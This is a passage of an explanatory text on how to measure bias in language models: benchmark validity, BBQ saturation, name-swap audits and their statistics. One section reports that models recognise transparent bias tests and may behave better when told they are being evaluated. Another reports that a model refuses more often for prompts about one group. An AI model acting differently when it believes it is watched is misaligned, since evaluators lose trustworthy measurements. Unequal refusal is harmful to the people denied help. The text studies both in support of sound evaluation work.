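
$$F^h(b \mid s, d) = F^h(b \mid s', d)$$

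where *F* is the distribution of the benefit. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should face the same range of outcomes, whatever their name or sex. The agency would presumably put income in *d* and nationality in *s*. Having children is harder to place, and the formula doesn't help with that.

Researchers have often skipped these steps. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty cited harms of allocation as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. "Racial bias" could mean that a model associated Black names with unpleasant words, or that a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns text about Black people and the second text by them, so fixing one may not help with the other. Blodgett and colleagues recommend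 stating which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

### Whether the score measures the harm

A test has *construct validity* if its score measures the thing it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes the idea from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. One of its examples is software that US health systems used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated cost as a measure of need. But equally ill people cost less if they have poor access to care, so software like this could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients. Only 18% of the patients one such system selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.

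A score also has to be *reliable*, meaning it comes out about the same when the evaluator repeats the measurement and nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, based on his pupils' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, though his teaching probably had not improved that much.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a broad concept into a number, using text that demeans social groups as an example. The evaluator chooses the groups, writes a definition and lists patterns to count, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. Annotators count the patterns in each output, and the total is the score. A colleague might notice that the list omits slurs, so a model could use them freely and score zero. The evaluator also has to check validity again in each new setting, because a history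 tutor that quotes wartime propaganda could get a high score without demeaning anyone.

### What BBQ measures

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one of the most widely used bias tests. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly.

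Accuracy on BBQ does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and its 20 errors split evenly between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. Model B answers 90 correctly, but all 10 of its errors are stereotyped. B is more accurate, but only B's errors favour the stereotype. BBQ also has a bias score that would show this difference, but developers more often report accuracy.

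*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models to see which benchmarks produced similar rankings. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The correlations differed by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), and the difference appeared in both older and newer models. The analysis did not control for general capability, which may explain part of the difference because capable models do better on most benchmarks.

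Knowledge can also make a model look worse. DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark in the study, gives the model a person's race, sex, age and education, has it predict whether the person earns more than $50,000, and compares the predictions between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may show a larger gap. That gap would be a serious fault in a lending tool, but perhaps not in a tool for economists.

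According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported at the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still includes BBQ, along with evaluations of political even-handedness and election integrity.

BBQ is also *saturated* for recent models, which means that nearly all of them get nearly the same score. In the ten-instrument comparison by Guey and colleagues, leading models mostly gave BBQ's neutral answer. BiasAsker, which asks models to compare groups directly, had become almost as uninformative. The median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, although Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time. Other instruments found some gender bias in the same models, so these results don't show that the models had none.

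### Ten instruments on the same ten models

Guey and colleagues tested ten leading models from the US, China and Europe, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. The 268 test items covered gender stereotypes about 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 items per instrument. The team put the results on a common scale, where positive scores favour men or match the stereotype and negative scores favour women. These are the results for the eight instruments that were not saturated:

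| Instrument | What the model does | Average size of bias | Average direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imagined person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring probe | Chooses between equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
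| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes a reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | None |
| BOLD | Writes freely | 0.06 | −0.04 | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Says yes or no to high-stakes decisions | 0.04 | 0.00 | None |

The size column leaves out the direction of each model's score. Reliability here means how similarly two halves of an instrument's items rank the models. "None" marks a negative reliability estimate.

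The finding that all eight instruments detect bias rests on a weak criterion, the average size of their scores. Sizes can't be negative, so even an unbiased model would almost always average above zero on a few dozen items. The evidence is much stronger for the first five instruments in the table, whose average direction kept the same sign in at least 95% of resamples. For Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, the average direction was about as often positive as negative.

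To compare the rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same average rank. For example, if three instruments rank three models ABC, BCA and CAB, *W* is 0. They found *W* = 0.07 for the nine models that all eight instruments could score. Eight random rankings would give about 0.12 on average and agree at least as well as the real ones 83% of the time (*p* = 0.83).

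An employer choosing a model could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test they used. Mistral Large had the largest bias of the ten models on Marked Personas, BiasLab, WinoBias and Reference Letters, but it scored 0.00 on the hiring probe, the best of any model.

The finding that models tend to favour women in forced-choice tests comes from only two instruments, BiasLab and the hiring probe. Guey and colleagues created both, and the hiring probe has only 12 items, so another team needs to replicate the finding. The pattern also varied with the characteristic. Models in the hiring probe chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions, while the two instruments gave opposite results on age. Smaller details of format can matter too. In tests of hiring, lending and medical triage, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that being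 listed first gave candidates an advantage as large as any demographic effect.

The rankings may have disagreed because the instruments were too noisy to separate ten similar models, or because they measured different things. To test these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. With larger differences between models, reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab. Agreement between instruments remained low, with *W* at 0.11 (*p* = 0.68) among the six added models alone.

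Guey and colleagues cautiously conclude that the instruments measure different things, but the control experiment does not rule out noise. Even with the extra models, OpinionQA's reliability was only 0.13. If it and BiasLab measured exactly the same trait, their expected correlation would be only about 0.17, the square root of the product of their reliabilities (0.13 × 0.22). The control also left out the two most reliable instruments, WinoBias and the hiring probe.

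Desai and colleagues provide better support for the conclusion, because they used many more models. They found that the race and gender versions of the same benchmark agreed much more closely than different benchmarks for the same group did, with a difference in average correlation of 0.72. This is evidence against treating gender bias as a single trait, since two benchmarks for a single trait should rank models similarly. A model's place in a ranking seems to depend heavily on the design of the test.

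The comparison of ten instruments has other limits. The team rebuilt every instrument instead of running the original code. With eight instruments and nine models, *W* had to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Results for social class were similar (*W* = 0.10). For age, *W* was significant at 0.32, but it was no longer significant after the team dropped the two instruments on which models barely differed.

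More items would help with noise. To raise an instrument's reliability from *r* to a target *r\**, an evaluator needs to multiply its length by

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring probe needs about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas needs 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab needs about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain. A longer test will rank models more consistently, but it will still measure the same kind of bias.

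### Refusals

Many evaluators discard refusals, such as "I can't assist with that request", and score only the remaining answers. If a model refuses to help one group more often, discarding refusals removes the evidence of that difference.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of 360 responses concerned attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person. Another 360 concerned actions, such as whether to help with housing. Llama 3.1 8B produced all 154 confirmed refusals. On attitudes, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On actions, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, respectively.

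Including the refusals in the scoring doesn't solve the problem. In the first set, Llama answered 40 of 60 American prompts and 17 of 60 North Korean ones. Suppose a scorer flags 8 of the American answers and 5 of the North Korean ones as biased, or 20% and 29%. If refusals count as unbiased, the rates fall to 8 of 60 and 5 of 60, or 13% and 8%. North Koreans now appear to be treated better than Americans because the model refused to answer more questions about them.

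Kashif and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they tried seven scoring methods, including word lists and *LLM judges*, which are models prompted to classify a text as biased or not. On the first set, adding refusals cut the ratio of North Korean to American bias from 2.16 to 1.95 for one word list and from 4.96 to 3.78 for one judge. The ratio rose for only one method, a word list called HurtLex. This was an accident, because HurtLex contains the word "can", which the software had extracted from "can't".

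Finding the refusals also takes care. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which the original search did not match. Missing them would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Evaluators can fix this by reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the scores of completed answers. For Llama's first set, those rates were 72% and 33%. Kashif and colleagues studied small models, only one of which refused anything, and prompts about North Korea may trigger caution about sanctions. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is in current products, but checking for unequal refusals takes little effort.

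A refusal can also be reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in the hiring probe, with the explanation that it could not choose from names alone. Guey and colleagues suggest recording "declined" as a separate outcome, because counting refusals as unbiased would give a model credit for not answering.

### Looking beyond hiring and lending

Laws and audits concentrate on areas such as employment and credit, but AI agents now also shop, book appointments and send messages for people. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for disparities across everyday life, using the activities in a US government survey of how people spend their time. GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios with two reasonable options, then chose between them while playing 20 different people from each racial, gender or political group.

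The search found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant disparity. Only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with all characters in the other political groups. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as a booking portal instead of a text message, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed a Native American or Pacific Islander user preferred informal channels might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with less evidence in a dispute. A conventional list of high-risk uses would probably not cover this kind of disparity.

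The 506 cases do not show how common such disparities are, because the team rewrote scenarios that showed none, up to three times. Even if the groups never differed, four attempts at a 5% significance threshold could produce about 150 false positives from the 804 combinations tested. Chance is still a poor explanation for most of the cases, because when the team reran 306 of them on two other models, the groups' choices followed broadly the same order in more than 90%. A bigger limitation is that the team told the models to play members of each group, and an agent working for a real Native American user might behave differently.

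To rank the cases already found, Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people to choose which of two more deserved review, collecting 8,010 choices. Participants noticed some harms that the size of a disparity would not reveal. One objected that a scenario about a fishing tournament made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. But participants also accepted stereotypes they found believable, such as women sounding an alarm when a stranger came to the door. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Such judgements can suggest what to investigate, but they would be a poor way to decide which disparities are harmless.

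### Matching the test to the purpose

Evaluators are more likely to detect a disparity if they test broadly, for example by using several formats, looking at everyday tasks and recording refusals. A broad search will turn up flukes, so they should repeat any striking result on new items. They should give very little weight to finding no disparity on a saturated benchmark.

Comparing models is harder. A buyer should choose one task close to the intended use, run every candidate model on it, and check that the models rank similarly on each half of the test items. If they don't, the buyer should treat the models as tied. Even a reliable ranking supports only a narrow claim, such as "model A showed a smaller gender gap than model B when shortlisting nurses".

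To answer a legal question, an evaluator has to start from the law and work back to the test. The 273 decisions in favour of working-class candidates are one of the largest effects that Guey and colleagues found, but Title VII does not cover social class. The evaluator also needs a real decision to measure, which is why Raman and colleagues decline to set a fixed standard, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, for general-purpose models. An employer that uses such a model to screen applicants for a particular job has a selection rate to measure, and a lawyer can say which groups to compare.

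## Testing with matched inputs

If a system consistently favours one of two applications that differ only in the name, the change of name is the reason. Records of real applicants rarely establish cause this directly, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. Matched-input testing began decades before language models, with people enquiring about flats to test for housing discrimination.

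### From paired testers to invented CVs

Organisations in the United States look for housing discrimination by sending pairs of testers, one white and one from a minority, to ask about the same home. Ross explains in *Paired Testing Methodology* that the organisers match the two on whatever is relevant to the transaction and keep the circumstances of their visits very similar. In one such test, a Virginia apartment company told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no vacancies, and told a white tester, Kent Willis, that it did. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that testers who receive false information about vacancies can sue under the Fair Housing Act, even if they never meant to rent. Coleman could sue because the company had misled a real person, but when an evaluator sends invented applicants to a model, there is nobody in her position.

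The US government uses the same method to measure discrimination across the country. For HUD's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial And Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013), testers visited estate agents and landlords in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned 17% fewer homes to Black homebuyers than to white homebuyers, according to Fair Housing NC's *Study Finds More Subtle Housing Discrimination Persists in US*.

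Human testers are expensive, no two are identical, and those who know a study's purpose may unintentionally behave differently. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan tried to avoid these problems by answering more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They randomly gave half of the CVs names like Emily Walsh and the other half names like Lakisha Washington. Employers called back about 10% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.7% of those with Black-sounding names. The 2004 journal version became the model for most later name experiments, including those on AI.

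An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different CVs and rely on randomisation to even out the differences between them. A language model normally retains no information between separate requests, so an evaluator can submit the same CV under every name, which makes the comparison much more precise.

### Choosing profiles and names

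The *base profiles* are the applications before anyone adds a name. They should include many borderline cases, because a model has little room to discriminate when the right answer is obvious. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign a priority from 1 to 5 to emergency calls. They varied details such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man or mentioned Islamic dress. When the call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or hostage-taking, these details moved the priority by only 0.015 points on average. For ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, the average was 0.207 points.

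Names have to signal the intended group to the reader. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from birth records, then showed CVs to people in public places in Chicago and asked about the applicant's race. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but were not perceived that way by many people. Evaluators now often use names that other researchers have validated on people. It also helps to ask the model which group each name suggests, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did in an audit of CV screening, because a model that misses the signal will look unbiased. Several names per group are better than one, in case a model reacts to something peculiar to a single name.

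Results from names may not hold for other cues to a person's race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, stated each candidate's race or sex outright and traced the score gaps in six small models mainly to that label. Real CVs seldom include such a label, so a name is usually closer to what a hiring model will receive.

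### Crossing names with profiles

In a *fully crossed* design, every name appears on every profile, so no group can have better qualifications than another. In their tests of hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 profiles with 40 names to get 480 applications for each field.

Vohra and Ravikiran also discovered by accident what happens without full crossing. In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, they used only some of the combinations of name and application, and their scheduling formula happened to put Black-coded names on weaker applications. Under one new wording, the models rated applications with Black-coded names 3.01 out of 5 on average and those with white-coded names 3.43, which looks like serious racial bias. After the researchers reassigned the names so that every application had the same quota from each group, the averages were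 3.23 and 3.17.

When a prompt contains several candidates, their order also needs to be controlled. Among four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 rank positions on average. If an evaluator always put the white-coded name first, this order effect would look like racial bias. Rotating the order so that each group appears equally often in each position prevents this.

### Counting the pairs

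Suppose an evaluator submits 1,000 CVs under name A and again under name B, with these results:

| | Selected under B | Rejected under B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected under A | 460 | 60 |
| Rejected under A | 40 | 440 |

The model selects 520 CVs under name A and 500 under name B, or 52% and 50%. In 900 of the pairs the two names got the same answer, so all the evidence about which name the model prefers comes from the other 100. If it preferred neither, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The evaluator would expect about 50 in each direction, with a standard deviation of 5, and 60 is two standard deviations above that. McNemar's test puts this in a formula, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs in which only A or only B succeeded:

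$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{100} = 4$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.046, so a model with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 4.6% of the time. An evaluator who compared 52% with 50% as if they came from separate groups of CVs would get *p* ≈ 0.37 and probably report no difference.

The two selection rates are not enough to run the test. In an earlier version of this example, also with rates of 52% and 50%, 35 CVs succeeded only under the white-coded name and 15 only under the Black-coded one. McNemar's statistic is then 8, and *p* is about 0.005. Evaluators should publish all four cells of the table. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly reported their results by employer. Nearly 9% of employers favoured the white-coded applicants and about 3.7% favoured the Black-coded ones. The rest treated both groups alike, mostly by calling no applicants back.

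The 60–40 result is fairly weak evidence. An exact version of the test, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives *p* ≈ 0.057, above the conventional 0.05 threshold instead of below it. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.04 to 3.96 percentage points. If the true gap is two points and changing the name changes the decision in a tenth of pairs, an evaluator needs roughly 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and has about a 50% chance with 1,000.

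The impact ratio is still 0.96, so the evaluator can truthfully report both that the name appears to have changed some decisions and that the gap is much too small to trigger the usual screen for disparate impact.

The name change may not have caused all 100 reversals, because a model that answers with some randomness would give different answers to some CVs even if the name stayed the same. The evaluator can measure this by submitting each CV twice under the same name. If 90 CVs get two different answers in that control, most of the 100 reversals were probably random, although the 60–40 imbalance would still be evidence of a preference. Swapping two names from the same group is another useful control, because the model's decisions may depend on the particular name and not on race.

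Repeated runs reduce this randomness, but they don't add new CVs. If the evaluator ran the 1,000 pairs ten times and got the same answers each time, counting these as 10,000 pairs would raise McNemar's statistic from 4 to 40 without adding any information about other CVs. It is better to average the runs for each pair before comparing the averages. The wording can also vary between runs. Guey's team ran each version of each emergency call 30 times per model and language, with different opening and closing phrases such as "Hi, can you hear me?", but used the same phrases for both versions of a call.

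### Avoiding flukes and blind spots

A *p*-value of 0.046 is some evidence of bias if the evaluator chose that comparison in advance, but very little if it is the lowest of many. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. With 36 independent comparisons and no real bias, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 84%. Evaluators can address this by writing down one primary test before they collect data and applying a stricter standard to the rest.

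The simplest such standard, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, each would need a *p*-value below about 0.0014. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with a threshold of *k* × 0.05/36, and accepts every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. This limits the expected share of flukes among the accepted results to 5%. The *p*-value of 0.046 from the worked example would almost certainly fail under either method.

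A test can also be too weak to find a disparity that is really there. To check for this, the evaluator can plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
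| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but the analysis could distinguish only the two larger ones from zero. The dispute that prompted the study concerned effects below 0.10.

Planting a disparity in the results checks the statistics but not whether the models detected the names, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. An evaluator could check both by adding to the test a model with a known bias, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured white-coded names in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

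### Does bias reverse between rating and ranking?

A matched-input test can show bias in favour of different groups depending on which decision it measures. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 CVs under men's and women's names to several models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical CVs, but most of the models recommended lower pay for the women.

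*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, July 2026) proposes that differences in test format explain much of the disagreement between bias audits. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, based on real GoFundMe campaigns, and gave them names that signal race and sex. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 between several people.

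When models rated appeals one at a time, they gave slightly higher ratings to those with minority names, by 0.09 points for Black names, 0.06 for Hispanic names and 0.05 for Asian names. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian names 0.067 positions behind white ones. Hispanic names came 0.044 positions behind, though the confidence interval just included zero, and there was no clear effect for Black names. The shift from favouring minority names to disfavouring them is therefore well supported only for Asian names, and it is small.

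The results were more striking when the models divided money between appeals. In *transparent* prompts, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In *disguised* prompts, the appeals also described different situations, which Lukk rotated between groups so that no group had better stories overall. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones. Lukk concluded that tests with identical applications understate the disparities that models produce in more realistic conditions.

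That conclusion may be right, but the dollar figures only weakly support it. Like the figures in the comparison of ten bias instruments, they ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation alone can push them above zero. Allocations vary much more when the appeals differ, so some of the increase from $36 to $121 could be noise. A useful control would be to run disguised prompts in which every name comes from the same group and calculate the gaps between arbitrary sets of names.

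### The September follow-up

Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, where bias has more serious legal consequences. They sent 40,726 requests to five American and Chinese models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. They used transparent and disguised prompts, as Lukk did, and added the same-group control.

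None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The primary test was whether the difference between Black-coded and white-coded applicants in hiring changed when applicants were ranked instead of rated. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported. The choice of primary test was also odd, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names. The tests for Asian and Hispanic names were closer to Lukk's original claim. They found no reversal either, but their intervals were even wider.

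A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no bias or that the test was too small. An *equivalence test* helps to tell these apart. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than that. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's estimates:

| Black-coded compared with white-coded names in hiring | Estimate | Margin | Effects ruled out |
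|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, points out of 5 | +0.047 | 0.090 | Above 0.084 |
| Ranking, positions out of 4 | +0.008 | 0.067 | Above 0.052 |

Both results fall inside the margins, the first only just. Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing that their original sample could rule out only ranking effects above 0.174 positions. They disclose this, and adding data is a reasonable response to an imprecise estimate, but the ranking test was no longer one planned in advance. In lending and triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as Lukk's. The margins are also based on what Lukk found, and nobody has shown that a smaller bias is harmless.

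The shortlisting result is probably the most useful one for an employer. The models shortlisted 56% of applications overall, and the rate for Black-coded names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white-coded names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. If that interval held for real applications, at most about five fewer applicants per 1,000 with Black-coded names would be shortlisted.

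The ratings are less clear. In lending, Black-coded names scored 0.045 points higher, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074 and a *p*-value of roughly 0.002. To be the only one of 36 results to survive correction, it would need a *p*-value below about 0.0014. The advantage in hiring was almost the same size. A small preference for Black-coded names in ratings, about half as large as Lukk's, would fit these results well, and the fact that no result survived correction does not rule it out.

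The follow-up also leaves several larger questions open:

- It had no task in which models divided money, where Lukk's disguise made the most difference.
- The models could give tied ranks, so a forced choice between candidates might bring out preferences that this test missed.
- Each field had only 12 base profiles, all synthetic, and names were the only signal of race and sex.
- Reasoning was switched off where possible. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the rating advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but this was a small exploratory test.

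The follow-up study also reran Lukk's own charity appeals on its five models. The estimates were in the same direction as the originals, but both intervals included zero. So the reversal may be real for charity appeals, and the follow-up mainly casts doubt on whether it extends to hiring.

The follow-up's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, somewhat overstates its evidence. Being first in the list gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect once names and applications were balanced, and neither did having the models submit their decisions as software commands.

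### Whether models recognise bias tests

Four identical applications with different names look a lot like a bias test, and a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual. Lukk suggests this as a possible reason for the equal splits, and notes that models rarely split money equally when people differed only in why they needed help. But why someone needs help is arguably relevant to how much they should get, while their name isn't, so splitting the money equally between names could simply be the right answer.

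Vohra and Ravikiran included a better comparison, in which models ranked applications that were identical except for an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models ranked these applications equally in every case, as they did when the applications differed only in race. This fits the simple explanation that otherwise identical applications get the same rank, but doesn't prove it, because the models usually described the hobby prompts as bias tests too.

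How often models appear to recognise a test depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for, first with multiple-choice answers and later with an open question:

| Type of prompt | Called a bias test, multiple choice | Called a bias test, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, different races | 100% | 89% |
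| Identical applications, different hobbies | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, one race | 74% | 5% |

With multiple choice, models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" slightly more often for the varied prompts with no racial difference than for those with one, probably because the option itself suggested the answer. Responses to the open question are more believable, and suggest that models recognise the transparent tests but mostly miss the disguised ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of evaluation awareness more generally, where questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

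A model may also recognise a test without acting differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models. That bias was towards the models' own values rather than against a demographic group, so the result may not carry over to hiring.

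Evaluators can run a matched-input test with and without a note telling the model that it is being tested. If the gap between matched inputs shrinks when the note is included, the model behaves better when told it is being tested, and its results on transparent tests deserve less trust. If the gap stays the same, recognising the test may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised the test without the note. Disguised prompts help address the second possibility, but they require many more applications for the same precision.

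### Names also signal class

Employers may infer from a Black-coded name that an applicant is poor as well as Black. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether that inference could explain their results. Using birth records, they found little relationship between the callbacks each name received and the education of mothers whose children had that name. They also argued that if employers were reacting to class, a good address should have helped Black-coded applicants more than white-coded ones, but it did not.

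*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested what four language models infer from names alone. All four identified the intended race every time. One model also classed 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while another classed none of them that way. No model classed any white-coded name as lower status. These inferences may not affect decisions, however. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that the status a model associates with a name poorly predicts how the name changes the model's decisions.

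The natural solution is to compare Black and white names of the same class, but names common among the children of highly educated Black mothers give a weaker signal of race, according to research that *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes. Matching on class can therefore leave the evaluator with names that hardly signal race. Good data are also scarce. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, found that the main studies of how people perceive names published their results for individual names only as charts, without the numbers needed for matching.

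### Whether race can change on its own

Some scholars think that choosing better names would not fully solve the problem. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that discrimination should not be defined as the effect of changing someone's race while everything else stays the same. In her view, race is a social category made up of history, institutions and expectations, and skin colour and names are only signs of it. These expectations affect how people read everything else about a person. For example, because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, an employer may take the same high-school diploma to mean less on a Black applicant's CV. Changing only the name on a CV may therefore also change how an employer reads the rest of it.

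Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that tests like Bertrand and Mullainathan's can provide evidence of discrimination, but she objects to the usual explanation of why they do. An employer who dislikes freckles could fail the same kind of test, but few people would call that discrimination in the legal or moral sense. She says the results are convincing because most people already agree that Black and white applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment. Where people don't agree on that, the experiment can't settle whether the treatment was discriminatory. For example, if a man and a woman with the same CV wear identical skirts to an interview and only the woman gets the job, people will disagree about whether the man suffered sex discrimination.

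Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this to the problem of class. If seeing someone as Black normally includes assuming they are poorer, a test that removes the assumption removes part of the effect of race. An evaluator might still have a good reason to remove the assumption, such as a view that only some racial assumptions are discriminatory, but that would be a view about fairness, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend it.

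Other philosophers have tried to show that race can be a cause even if it consists of many other things. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail. Similarly, changing a name can be one way of changing race. This answers the claim that causal models can't represent race at all, but the researcher still has to decide which features make up race, and people can dispute that choice.

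Their approach suggests testing whether different cues for race have the same effect. We can say the bird responds to red because every shade of red has the same effect on it. Similarly, if names, dialect and an explicit statement of race all moved a model's decisions by about the same amount, it would be reasonable to say that the model responds to race. In the experiment with 14.8 million prompts, the effects of different cues overlapped only partly. Until evaluators have tried several cues, they can more safely report that a model favoured white-coded names than that it favoured white applicants.

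Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that both sides share, which is that a causal effect of race has to hold everything else equal. Let *y*(*z*, *v*) be the decision about an applicant of race *z* with other traits *v*. An effect of race is then

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v')$$

The usual matched-input test holds all other traits equal between the two groups (*v* = *v′*). Leavitt argues that researchers may also let these traits differ as they typically do between the groups, and that this measures an equally valid causal effect but answers a different question. He reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters in the US prefer Hispanic candidates. He found a preference when the candidates' other traits varied with their ethnicity, but not when those traits were equal.

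Suppose a hiring model does not use names but shortlists 60% of applicants from the suburbs and 40% from the inner city. Race has no effect when the address is held fixed. But if 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live in the suburbs, the model will shortlist 56% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, a gap of ten percentage points. US law would treat the comparison at a fixed address mainly as a question of disparate treatment and the comparison of overall shortlisting rates mainly as one of disparate impact.

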